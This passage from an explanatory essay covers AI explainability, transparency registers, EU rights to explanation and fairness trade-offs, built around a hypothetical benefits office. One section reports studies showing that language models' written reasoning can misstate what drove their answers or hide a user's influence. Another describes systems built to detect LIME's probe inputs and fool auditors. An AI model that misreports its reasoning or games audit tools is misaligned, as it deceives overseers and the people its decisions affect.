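- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
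- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so an explanation can satisfy it and still be false or unintelligible. The second and third can conflict. A printout of every number inside a large model would be accurate but mean nothing to an applicant. "Your income did not match our records" is clear but may leave out most of what happened. An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is wrong, as when a system flags an innocent applicant and correctly reports that a mismatch in the records caused the flag.

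Phillips and colleagues illustrate the principle of knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird, and if a photograph is too blurry, it should decline to name a species. This principle protects people even if nobody reads the explanation. Michigan's MiDAS software violated this principle by accusing people whose scanned documents it could not read.

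The NIST report accepts that some AI systems may not need to explain anything, and applies its principles to those that do. It also judges people's explanations by the same principles and finds that they do poorly. In experiments on "choice blindness", people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Jurors misunderstand most kinds of explanation that forensic scientists give them. A caseworker's account of why a file looked suspicious may therefore be no more accurate than a machine's.

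### How explanations are made

Some models are simple enough to read, so the model is its own explanation. Suppose the benefits system adds up points and flags any application that scores 50 or more:

score = 5 × (recorded minus declared monthly income, in hundreds of dollars) + 10 × (changes of address in two years) + 15 (if a document is missing)

One applicant declared $1,200 a month, but the tax records show $1,900. The applicant has moved twice and supplied every document. Their score is 5 × 7 + 10 × 2 + 0 = 55, so the system flags them. Anyone with the formula can check the sum and argue about whether moving house should count.

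When a model is too complicated to read, a second program can estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple model to those results. Another, SHAP, uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from default values, switches the inputs to the applicant's real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes.

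Suppose a complicated model gives a typical application a risk score of 10. Adding only this applicant's income gap raises the score to 20, adding only their two moves leaves it at 10, and adding both raises it to 50.

| Order | Added by the income gap | Added by the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Income gap first | 10 | 30 |
| Moves first | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The two contributions, 25 and 15, add up to the 40 points that separate this applicant from a typical one.

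A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest one. To find one for the points system, write *g* for the income gap in hundreds of dollars. The two moves count for 20 points, so the system would not have flagged the applicant if

5*g* + 20 < 50, or *g* < 6

The office could therefore write, "If the tax records had shown less than $1,800 a month instead of $1,900, the system would not have flagged your application." An applicant whose tax record wrongly includes a one-off payment would then know which figure to dispute.

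The office could just as truthfully write that the applicant would have avoided a flag by moving once instead of twice, which would have lowered the score to 45, but nobody can act on that. The office chooses which counterfactual to send, and if it wants few appeals, it has a reason to prefer the useless one. A dishonest applicant could also learn from the useful one that declaring just over $1,300 would have been enough to avoid the flag. Neither counterfactual shows whether an income gap of $600 is a good reason to investigate anyone.

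### Explanations that misdescribe the system

An explanation is faithful if it states what drove the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes its definition from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg and warns that an explanation can fail by giving reasons that played no part or by leaving out reasons that did.

Contribution scores can mislead even when the program has calculated them correctly. In the example above, the applicant would score 20 instead of 50 without the moves, because the moves matter only in combination with the income gap. But the moves have a contribution score of 15, so a caseworker might expect the applicant to score 35 without them. A contribution score is an average over different orders, so it does not show what would happen if one fact changed.

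Developers can also build systems that cause the scoring program to produce misleading scores. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the altered copies on which LIME relies. These copies differ slightly from real cases, so a system can detect them and treat them differently. It could flag real applicants by neighbourhood but judge the copies by income alone, so that LIME's scores would show only income as a factor. Other researchers have shown that a developer can approximate an unfair model with readable models that look much fairer. In both cases, an auditor who sees only the explanations would miss the unfairness.

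### Language models' accounts of their own answers

Language models can write explanations of their answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) showed that this reasoning can misstate the cause of an answer. When the researchers put the correct option in the same position in every example question, the pattern influenced the models' answers, but their written explanations gave other reasons.

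Researchers have disagreed since then about how serious the problem is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions too, though rarely, and recommends using reasoning to spot unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning which omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. They are right about the distinction, but it does not help an applicant if the omitted influence decided the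 case.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models acknowledge following a user's suggestion. They asked each question once with the suggestion and then four times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. Of eleven leading models, nine acknowledged influential suggestions in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also said it had used the suggestion in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. When a model gives the answer a user suggested, the user therefore cannot tell whether the model reached it independently.

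Training can reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model on the results of this test, and its accuracy at reporting influence rose from 0.49 to 0.86 (chance is 0.50). Training a model to report the influence only in its reasoning did not work, because the reports did not carry over to the final answer that users read.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model first judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

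gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 80% to 86% correct predictions is a gain of 30% (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Across 18 models the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

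Readers also find it hard to tell which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models' solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from each step to measure how much that step changed the probability of reaching the final answer. In one solution, two remarks about a possible error looked almost identical, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than chance, but fell well short of what was possible. The written steps made a difference more often on hard problems than on easy ones, which fits earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer.

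An explanation that openly admits bias is not good evidence that a model can be trusted. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, were told which writing was the teenager's, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, but it was also the model that the bias influenced most.

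### The argument that explanation is a precondition

The argument for requiring an explanation before delegation has three premises:

1. Delegating a decision is justified only if trust in the system is justified.
2. Trust in the system is justified only if someone understands how it reaches its outputs.
3. Only an explanation can provide that understanding.

If all three claims are true, nobody should delegate a decision to a system that lacks an explanation. The first claim holds for decisions with serious consequences, as long as "trust" includes simply expecting the machine to do its task well.

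In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London disputes the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them, and requiring an explanation first would have left patients in pain for decades.

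In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a person is justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. The evidence for reliability includes verification and validation, tests under varied conditions, the system's track record and the judgement of experts. They add that using a second algorithm to explain the first does not solve the problem, because someone then has to justify trusting the second. They also accept that the reliability of an output does not settle whether a doctor should act on it.

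Evidence that a model is reliable can miss dangerous errors. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from the records of pneumonia patients that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger, even though the model would have proved accurate when tested on past patients. The researchers caught the error because they could read the model's rules.

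London could reply that a test on old records does not validate a system for deciding whom to treat, and that a proper trial would have exposed the fault. He would be right, although the trial would have harmed patients and reading the rule did not. So the second premise is false as a general claim, since results alone can justify trust when they come from the system's actual use and someone keeps checking them. Understanding the system matters more where such results are missing. The benefits office never learns about the 100 cases its system misses, so it has more need to see what the system looks for than a hospital that follows up every patient.

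Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) bears on the third premise. She objects to explanations added to a complicated model afterwards. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. Phillips and colleagues report that she would avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no readable model is as accurate. One of her examples is a rule a few lines long, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts re-arrest about as well as a commercial risk score used by US courts.

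Rudin's argument is compatible with the third premise if reading a model counts as having an explanation, but it rules out most of what suppliers sell as explanation. Her advice suits the benefits system, whose inputs are mostly facts from a form. It is harder to follow for systems that read letters or scans, because nobody has a readable model that does this as well as an opaque one. An office can still learn a good deal about such a system by changing the input and watching the output, which requires no explanation from the system.

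### What explanations do to people

Explanations may help win people's trust even if results alone can justify it, but the link appears weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate in their summary, but it is weak on the scale they use. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. The studies differed so widely that, by the paper's figures, the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. In one project the paper describes, residents of a Vienna district used a tool that showed their carbon footprint. Detailed explanations of the calculation had little effect on their trust, which came mainly from knowing that researchers,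 not a company, had made the tool.

An explanation that increases trust is an improvement only if it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Those who saw explanations relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

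Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations cut over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to see. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check it. Explanations also helped in a study by Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, in which 213 people adjusted the settings of a virtual egg cooker on an AI's recommendation. A chart, a list of rules and a written text raised their success rate by similar amounts. The participants saw the resulting egg after every attempt, so they soon found out if they had misunderstood.

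The timing of an explanation matters too. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, such as by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but liked them least. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave people supporting explanations when their trust was low and arguments against the AI's answer when it was high, which reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38%.

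Many people look for evidence only when they are already suspicious. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, though the correlation was small (0.26). Those who trusted it less tended to check the underlying evidence. A caseworker who trusts an automated benefits system may therefore read its explanation without checking the applicant's bank statements.

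Readable models do not remove this danger. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much to take in. Rudin's advice still makes sense for auditors with time to study a formula, but it does not ensure that a busy caseworker will catch a mistaken flag.

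### What explanations are needed for

People ask for explanations for several purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

NIST observes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and the pneumonia case supports this. But engineers can often find the cause of a fault without an explanation from the system. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated odd model behaviour by editing prompts and observing what changed. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma-3-27B said that a line of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30, so the names had been causing it. Such an investigation costs a dollar or two. By contrast, three tools that read a model's internal activity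 did not help another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

A system's track record is usually a better guide to how much to trust it than an explanation of its decisions. A caseworker who knows that three in ten of the system's flags are right knows how much weight to give the next one. An explanation also helps if it points to a fact the caseworker can check in the file.

An applicant may need an explanation to contest a decision. Someone who is told only that the system flagged them does not know that the $1,900 in the tax records is the figure to dispute, and nobody can rebut a suspicion without knowing its grounds. The explanation must identify the facts that determined the outcome, but it need not describe the whole model. Applicants can challenge some other decisions without an explanation. If the office miscalculates a payment, for example, the applicant can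 work out the right amount from the published rules.

An explanation must also give the reason that actually drove the decision, or the applicant will disprove one that never mattered. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on small open models. A model chose among several films or people from short profiles, then named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. One model had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death, and chose that film once the profile did. In one group of three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear difference. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false because the profile already contained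 the fact the model said was missing. If a benefits office let such a model write its letters, many applicants would send in documents that the office already had or that would not change the outcome.

Respect for the person also calls for reasons, some of which have to come from the office. Phillips and colleagues begin with an oncologist who won a patient's trust by explaining the disease, setting out the options and answering questions. The patient felt like a partner in the treatment, and none of this depended on how a machine worked. The flagged applicant can fairly ask why the office investigates people over a $700 discrepancy when seven in ten flags are wrong. The office has to answer this itself, because contribution scores don't explain why it chose that rule.

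An office that investigates a random sample of unflagged applications can tell those applicants that it picked them by chance, which is a complete and honest answer that doesn't depend on any model. It owes a flagged applicant both the facts that led to the flag and its reasons for acting on them, and it cannot supply those facts if it does not know why the system flagged the application.

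## What is disclosed about a system and what disclosure does to trust

An applicant can ask for an explanation only after learning that a machine was involved. Disclosing the machine's involvement is a matter of transparency. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, NIST writes that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability can answer "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability can answer "why", including what the decision means to the user.

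For the applicant with the $700 income gap, the "what" is that the benefits office's software compared the application with the tax records, flagged it and opened an investigation. The "how" is that the gap and two changes of address came to 55 points. The "why" includes what a flag means, which is that about three in ten flags turn out to be right.

An office can be transparent about a system by publishing its purpose, its data and its record of mistakes, even if nobody can explain the system. It can also explain every flag to the applicant concerned and keep everything else secret, but then no applicant would learn how often the flags are wrong.

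### Who needs to know what

An organisation can disclose that it uses a machine, what the machine is for, what data it uses, how it performed in tests, how often it errs, and why it reached a particular result. Few people need all of this.

| Audience | What they have to do | What helps them |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Contest a decision | That a machine took part, the facts that counted, whom to ask |
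| The operator | Decide how much weight to give an output | Error rates, known weaknesses, recent changes |
| An auditor | Test the organisation's claims | Data, code, logs, full test results |
| The public | Judge whether the system should be in use | Purpose, cost, numbers of mistakes, who answers for them |

In 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, proposed that public offices publish a description of the whole decision process, the roles of the algorithm and the staff, an overview of the model and its training data, and the reasons for designing the process that way. The list omits error rates, which outsiders most need to judge a system.

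Recall and the false positive rate alone do not show what share of flags are wrong, so the benefits office would do best to publish the four counts behind them (400, 950, 100 and 8,550) and mark the 100 missed cases as an estimate from random checks.

### Public registers

In a public algorithm register, government bodies describe the algorithms they use on a standard form that anyone can read online. The Netherlands has one of the largest. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organisations had joined.

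The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes Smart Check, a real tool much like the invented office's, which the city tried out on welfare applications from April to July 2023. The tool used 15 data points, on matters such as housing, income and assets, to label each application as worth investigating or not. The entry lists the data sources, the impact assessments, and the employees who had to check a label before it could affect anyone. In the entry, Amsterdam also claims that the model chose applications better than its staff did and treated groups more equally on "almost all" sensitive characteristics.

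A reader learns a good deal about the procedure but cannot test the claim that the model was better, because the city gives no error rates for the model or the staff. The city also does not name the characteristics on which the model did no better. The entry lists the tool as out of use since September 2023, but the text, which was last changed two years later, still includes a promise of a decision once the pilot is over.

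The UK's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that the government first published in November 2021. Few bodies used it until the government made it compulsory. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the preceding 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

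The two totals are hard to compare. The British duty applies to central government departments and certain national public bodies, so it would not cover a city benefits office, whereas municipalities supply many of the entries in the Dutch register. The Dutch total also counts some software more than once. For instance, two entries use the same words to describe a program that blacks out personal data in documents.

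Critics of the registers mostly complain that they are incomplete. In December 2024, the campaign group Open State's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) put the Dutch register's coverage at 2% of the government algorithms with a significant impact on people, two years after the register's launch. Ministries had supplied only 4% of the entries. Members of parliament pressed for faster progress, and the Dutch government replied in 2025 that departments would register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year.

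Progress since then has been uneven, even within one ministry. In a 2025 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that customs had published all 48 of its significant algorithms, while the tax authority had published 35 of the 84 it had identified. The agency that pays household allowances, whose mistakes affect people with little money, was not due to follow until 2026.

The 2% figure depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist, and nobody has a full count. British departments met their target of publishing every tool in scope by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools they had identified by March of that year. A gap in a register is as ambiguous as a missing audit report in New York. Maastricht and Dordrecht have joined the Dutch register without publishing anything, which could mean they have nothing to declare or that nobody has looked.

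### The right to an explanation in EU law

A register describes a system in general. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects on them is based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

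A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score rated her credit standing as very good, the opposite of what the operator had received.

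An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligations. She sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should hand over her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and a year of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

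The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their own case. However complicated the system, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because few people could follow either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation of the kind described earlier. The right is meant to let people contest the decision, so a benefits office that picked the counterfactual nobody can act on would have trouble defending its choice.

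Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to material containing other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the outcome of that weighing in advance.

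The GDPR right concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a machine's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including judging whether someone qualifies for public benefits. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. If caseworkers at the benefits office read each flagged file and decided for themselves, an applicant would probably have to rely on Article 86, and the office might reply that opening an investigation does not affect the applicant seriously enough for the article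 to apply.

### Whether publishing information raises trust

Governments usually justify registers by saying that openness builds public trust. Before the UK drew up its standard, CDEI commissioned research on whether openness would have that effect. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), researchers recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and levels of trust in institutions, and 32 completed the study. Over four weeks, the participants discussed algorithms for parking, recruitment and policing, online and in groups of six, and designed the notices they wanted to see.

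The participants wanted every kind of information to be public but expected to read almost none of it unless something went wrong. BritainThinks concluded that published records alone were unlikely to affect trust much, since few people would know to look for them. Signs and letters sent to the people affected were more promising. The participants wanted these to state what the algorithm does, why the office uses it and how to ask a question, with everything else available on request.

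The study recorded what 32 people expected to do, but did not measure their trust before and after they came across a real record. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that officials evaluated the records' effect on trust in March 2026, but mentions only that the evaluation "provided insights".

Much heavier publicity also seems to have changed general attitudes only a little. CDEI polled the British public before and after August 2020, when an algorithm that graded school exams caused a national row. Among people who knew that algorithms help make decisions about individuals, the share who objected in principle rose from 19% to 23%. But the question was about a "fair and accurate" algorithm, so people who had concluded that real algorithms are neither fair nor accurate could still have approved of it.

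Information can have a clearer effect on people who are already dealing with a system. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, found that students thought automatic graders were more accurate when the graders were transparent. As with explanations, this is a gain only if the graders' actual accuracy justified the better opinion.

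### Admitting that a machine did the work

Disclosing that someone used AI can reduce trust in that person. *Disclosing AI use can backfire* (Ober, 2025), written for the University of Arizona, summarises 13 experiments that the university's Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves. Softening the disclosure, even by stating that a human had reviewed the AI's output, did not remove the effect.

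In a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to a sense that the work is no longer legitimate. In their experiment, people who learned that someone had used AI found that person's way of working less typical, then the person less committed to the job, and finally the work less authentic.

These findings concern trust in the person or firm that used the AI, so they do not show that people think badly of the system. Some of the drop in trust may be justified. Students who assumed that a professor had read their essays trusted the professor partly because of that false belief, which disclosure corrected. Whether they then trusted the professor too little depends on how good the grading was.

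Concealing AI use damages trust more than disclosing it does if the concealment is discovered. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar pattern in a 1,500-person experiment with public health messages. When readers were told at the outset that AI had written a message, they found it less credible and retained 17% less of it, but the institution kept its credibility. Telling them afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source.

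Disclosure therefore preserves more trust than concealment only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure lowers students' trust in a professor by 16% and exposure would lower it by 24%, a figure invented for the example. A professor who cares only about being trusted will conceal the AI use unless the chance of exposure is above 16 ÷ 24, or two in three. The real chance may be much lower, since Long's readers did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. A voluntary rule would then leave honest professors less trusted than those who conceal their AI use, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory and check compliance.

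### Information and the means to assess it

The argument that transparency builds trust rests on two claims. People tend to assume the worst about what an organisation hides, so openness reduces suspicion. An organisation that expects scrutiny also has a reason to fix its faults first, which makes its systems more trustworthy. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that secrecy worsened several scandals, including Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which pursued benefit claimants for debts they did not owe, and that earlier publication could have reduced some of the harm.

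O'Neill holds that people should place and refuse trust intelligently, but information helps them do so only if they can assess it, and most people cannot tell from a register entry whether a system is any good. CDEI, citing O'Neill, warned against assuming that more transparency will inevitably bring more trust, because incomplete or complex information can leave people more worried than before. Such information can also falsely reassure them. The woman in the Austrian case received information that was clear and brief but contradicted the assessment the operator had used. She could tell something was wrong only because she already knew that the operator had turned her down.

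Defenders of transparency can reply that most people don't need to assess the information themselves. Few passengers read air accident reports, but they are safer because engineers do. Participants in the BritainThinks study also expected journalists and researchers to examine the records for them and raise any concerns. On this account, the 1,450 descriptions could be worth publishing even if the public never opens them.

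The reply holds where somebody competent is checking and has enough information to do so. A journalist who opened Amsterdam's entry would find no numbers to test. An auditor needs the logs and past cases, which an office can rightly withhold from the public to protect applicants' privacy or to avoid helping cheats. Under the trade-secret procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the authority or court likewise sees information that may be withheld from the individual. The process is slow, however. In that case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the first Austrian court's decision and the ruling in Luxembourg.

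Delegation therefore does not require full publication, because an independent inspector with complete access could establish that a confidential system works. For decisions about other people, somebody outside the organisation must still be able to check its claims, and those affected must learn enough to object. The benefits office could meet both requirements by giving an auditor its records and telling every flagged applicant that software selected the file and which facts counted. If it also published the 950 wrongful flags, public trust in the system might well fall. That would not be a reason to withhold them, since people who had taken a flag as a sign of guilt had been trusting the system too much.

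## Objectivity, bias and fairness

The benefits office's published totals would show that it wrongly flags 950 applicants a year, but not who they are. If most of them came from one part of the city or shared a nationality, those people could object to the system even if they thought the total was reasonable. Lists of conditions for delegation cover this under "freedom from bias", which people use to mean several things.

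Objectivity, the word NIST used in 2019 and later replaced, means that nothing distorts a system's output. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error in a consistent direction. Kitchen scales that always read 50 grams too high are biased, while scales that read too high as often as too low are imprecise. Lawyers use "bias" to mean discrimination, and US courts have distinguished two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Fairness is a moral judgement about how a decision treats people.

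The points system described earlier adds ten points for each recent change of address. It may be objective in that it counts every move correctly, yet still flag far more young tenants than elderly homeowners. Whether that is unfair depends on whether moving house is a good enough reason to investigate someone, which address records cannot show. Removing bias between groups doesn't guarantee fairness either. As NIST points out, predictions can be balanced across groups while people with disabilities still cannot use the system. Blind applicants, for example, may be unable to complete an online form even if the system flags every group at the same rate.

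### Where bias comes from

In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), NIST describes three sources of bias, all of which can operate without anyone being prejudiced.

Systemic bias comes from institutions whose practices favour some groups over others, often because staff follow existing rules. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm flagged people without Dutch nationality more often and learned from its own results, which created a discriminatory loop, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's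 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

Computational and statistical bias comes from systematic errors in data or calculation, typically because a sample does not represent the population. Software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph is less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data. A benefits system trained only on online applications might treat blank spaces on a paper form as an attempt to hide information.

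Human-cognitive bias comes from the mental shortcuts people take when they interpret information. A caseworker who has just seen a flag may mistake an unexplained bank deposit, such as a loan from the applicant's sister, for hidden income. NIST warns that making people aware of such biases does not control them, so adding a human reviewer is not a reliable fix.

Sources of bias can reinforce one another. Suppose caseworkers have long been suspicious of people with irregular earnings and so have investigated them more often. The office's records will then contain more proven cases from that group, a model trained on them will flag the group more, and the caseworkers will take the flags as confirmation of their suspicion. Removing a protected characteristic from the data may not prevent this, because other facts can stand in for it. NIST's examples are postcodes, which can reveal race, and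 browsing history, which can reveal sex.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who reoffended, black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk.

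Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating had about the same precision, meaning it was right about equally often, for black and white defendants. Other researchers found that each score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had described the scores correctly. ProPublica had compared false positive rates and the share of reoffenders missed, while Northpointe had compared precision. Chouldechova proved that a score with equal precision must have unequal error rates when one group reoffends more often. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.

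### Why fairness measures conflict

The benefits office can run into the same problem. Suppose 5,000 of its 10,000 applicants live in the north of the city, where 8% of applications warrant an investigation, and the other 5,000 live in the south, where 2% do. That makes 400 true cases in the north and 100 in the south. The supplier offers two versions of the system, both with 80% recall in each area. One has equal precision in both areas, and the other has equal false positive rates.

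| Version | Area | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | North | 320 | 760 | 29.6% | 16.5% |
| Equal precision | South | 80 | 190 | 29.6% | 3.9% |
| Equal false positive rates | North | 320 | 460 | 41% | 10% |
| Equal false positive rates | South | 80 | 490 | 14% | 10% |

If precision is equal in both areas, a flag is equally likely to be correct wherever the applicant lives, but an innocent northerner is more than four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent southerner. Equalizing the false positive rates removes that disparity, but then two in five flags are correct in the north and one in seven in the south. A caseworker who knew this would have a reason to take northern flags more seriously, which would also be unequal treatment.

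Both versions catch 400 cases and wrongly flag 950 people, so a rule that compares only total losses cannot choose between them.

The conflict follows from what the measures mean. If *p* is the base rate in a group of *N* people, the system correctly flags recall × *p* × *N* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones, or 2.375 when precision is 29.6%. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* innocent people gives Chouldechova's identity:

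false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

The false positive rate is 0.087 × 2.375 × 0.8, or 16.5%, in the north and 0.0204 × 2.375 × 0.8, or 3.9%, in the south. If precision and recall are the same in both groups, the false positive rate depends only on the base rate. By the same identity, with equal precision and recall for black and white defendants, COMPAS would still have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

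The office could equalise both precision and the false positive rate by giving up equal recall. But if it matched the north to the southern figures, it would catch only about 75 of the 400 northern cases, a recall of 19%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. It considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance in every group, the average score of innocent people should be the same in every group, and the average score of true cases should also be the same in every group. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of these situations. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with caseworkers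 would not avoid it.

### Choosing between the measures

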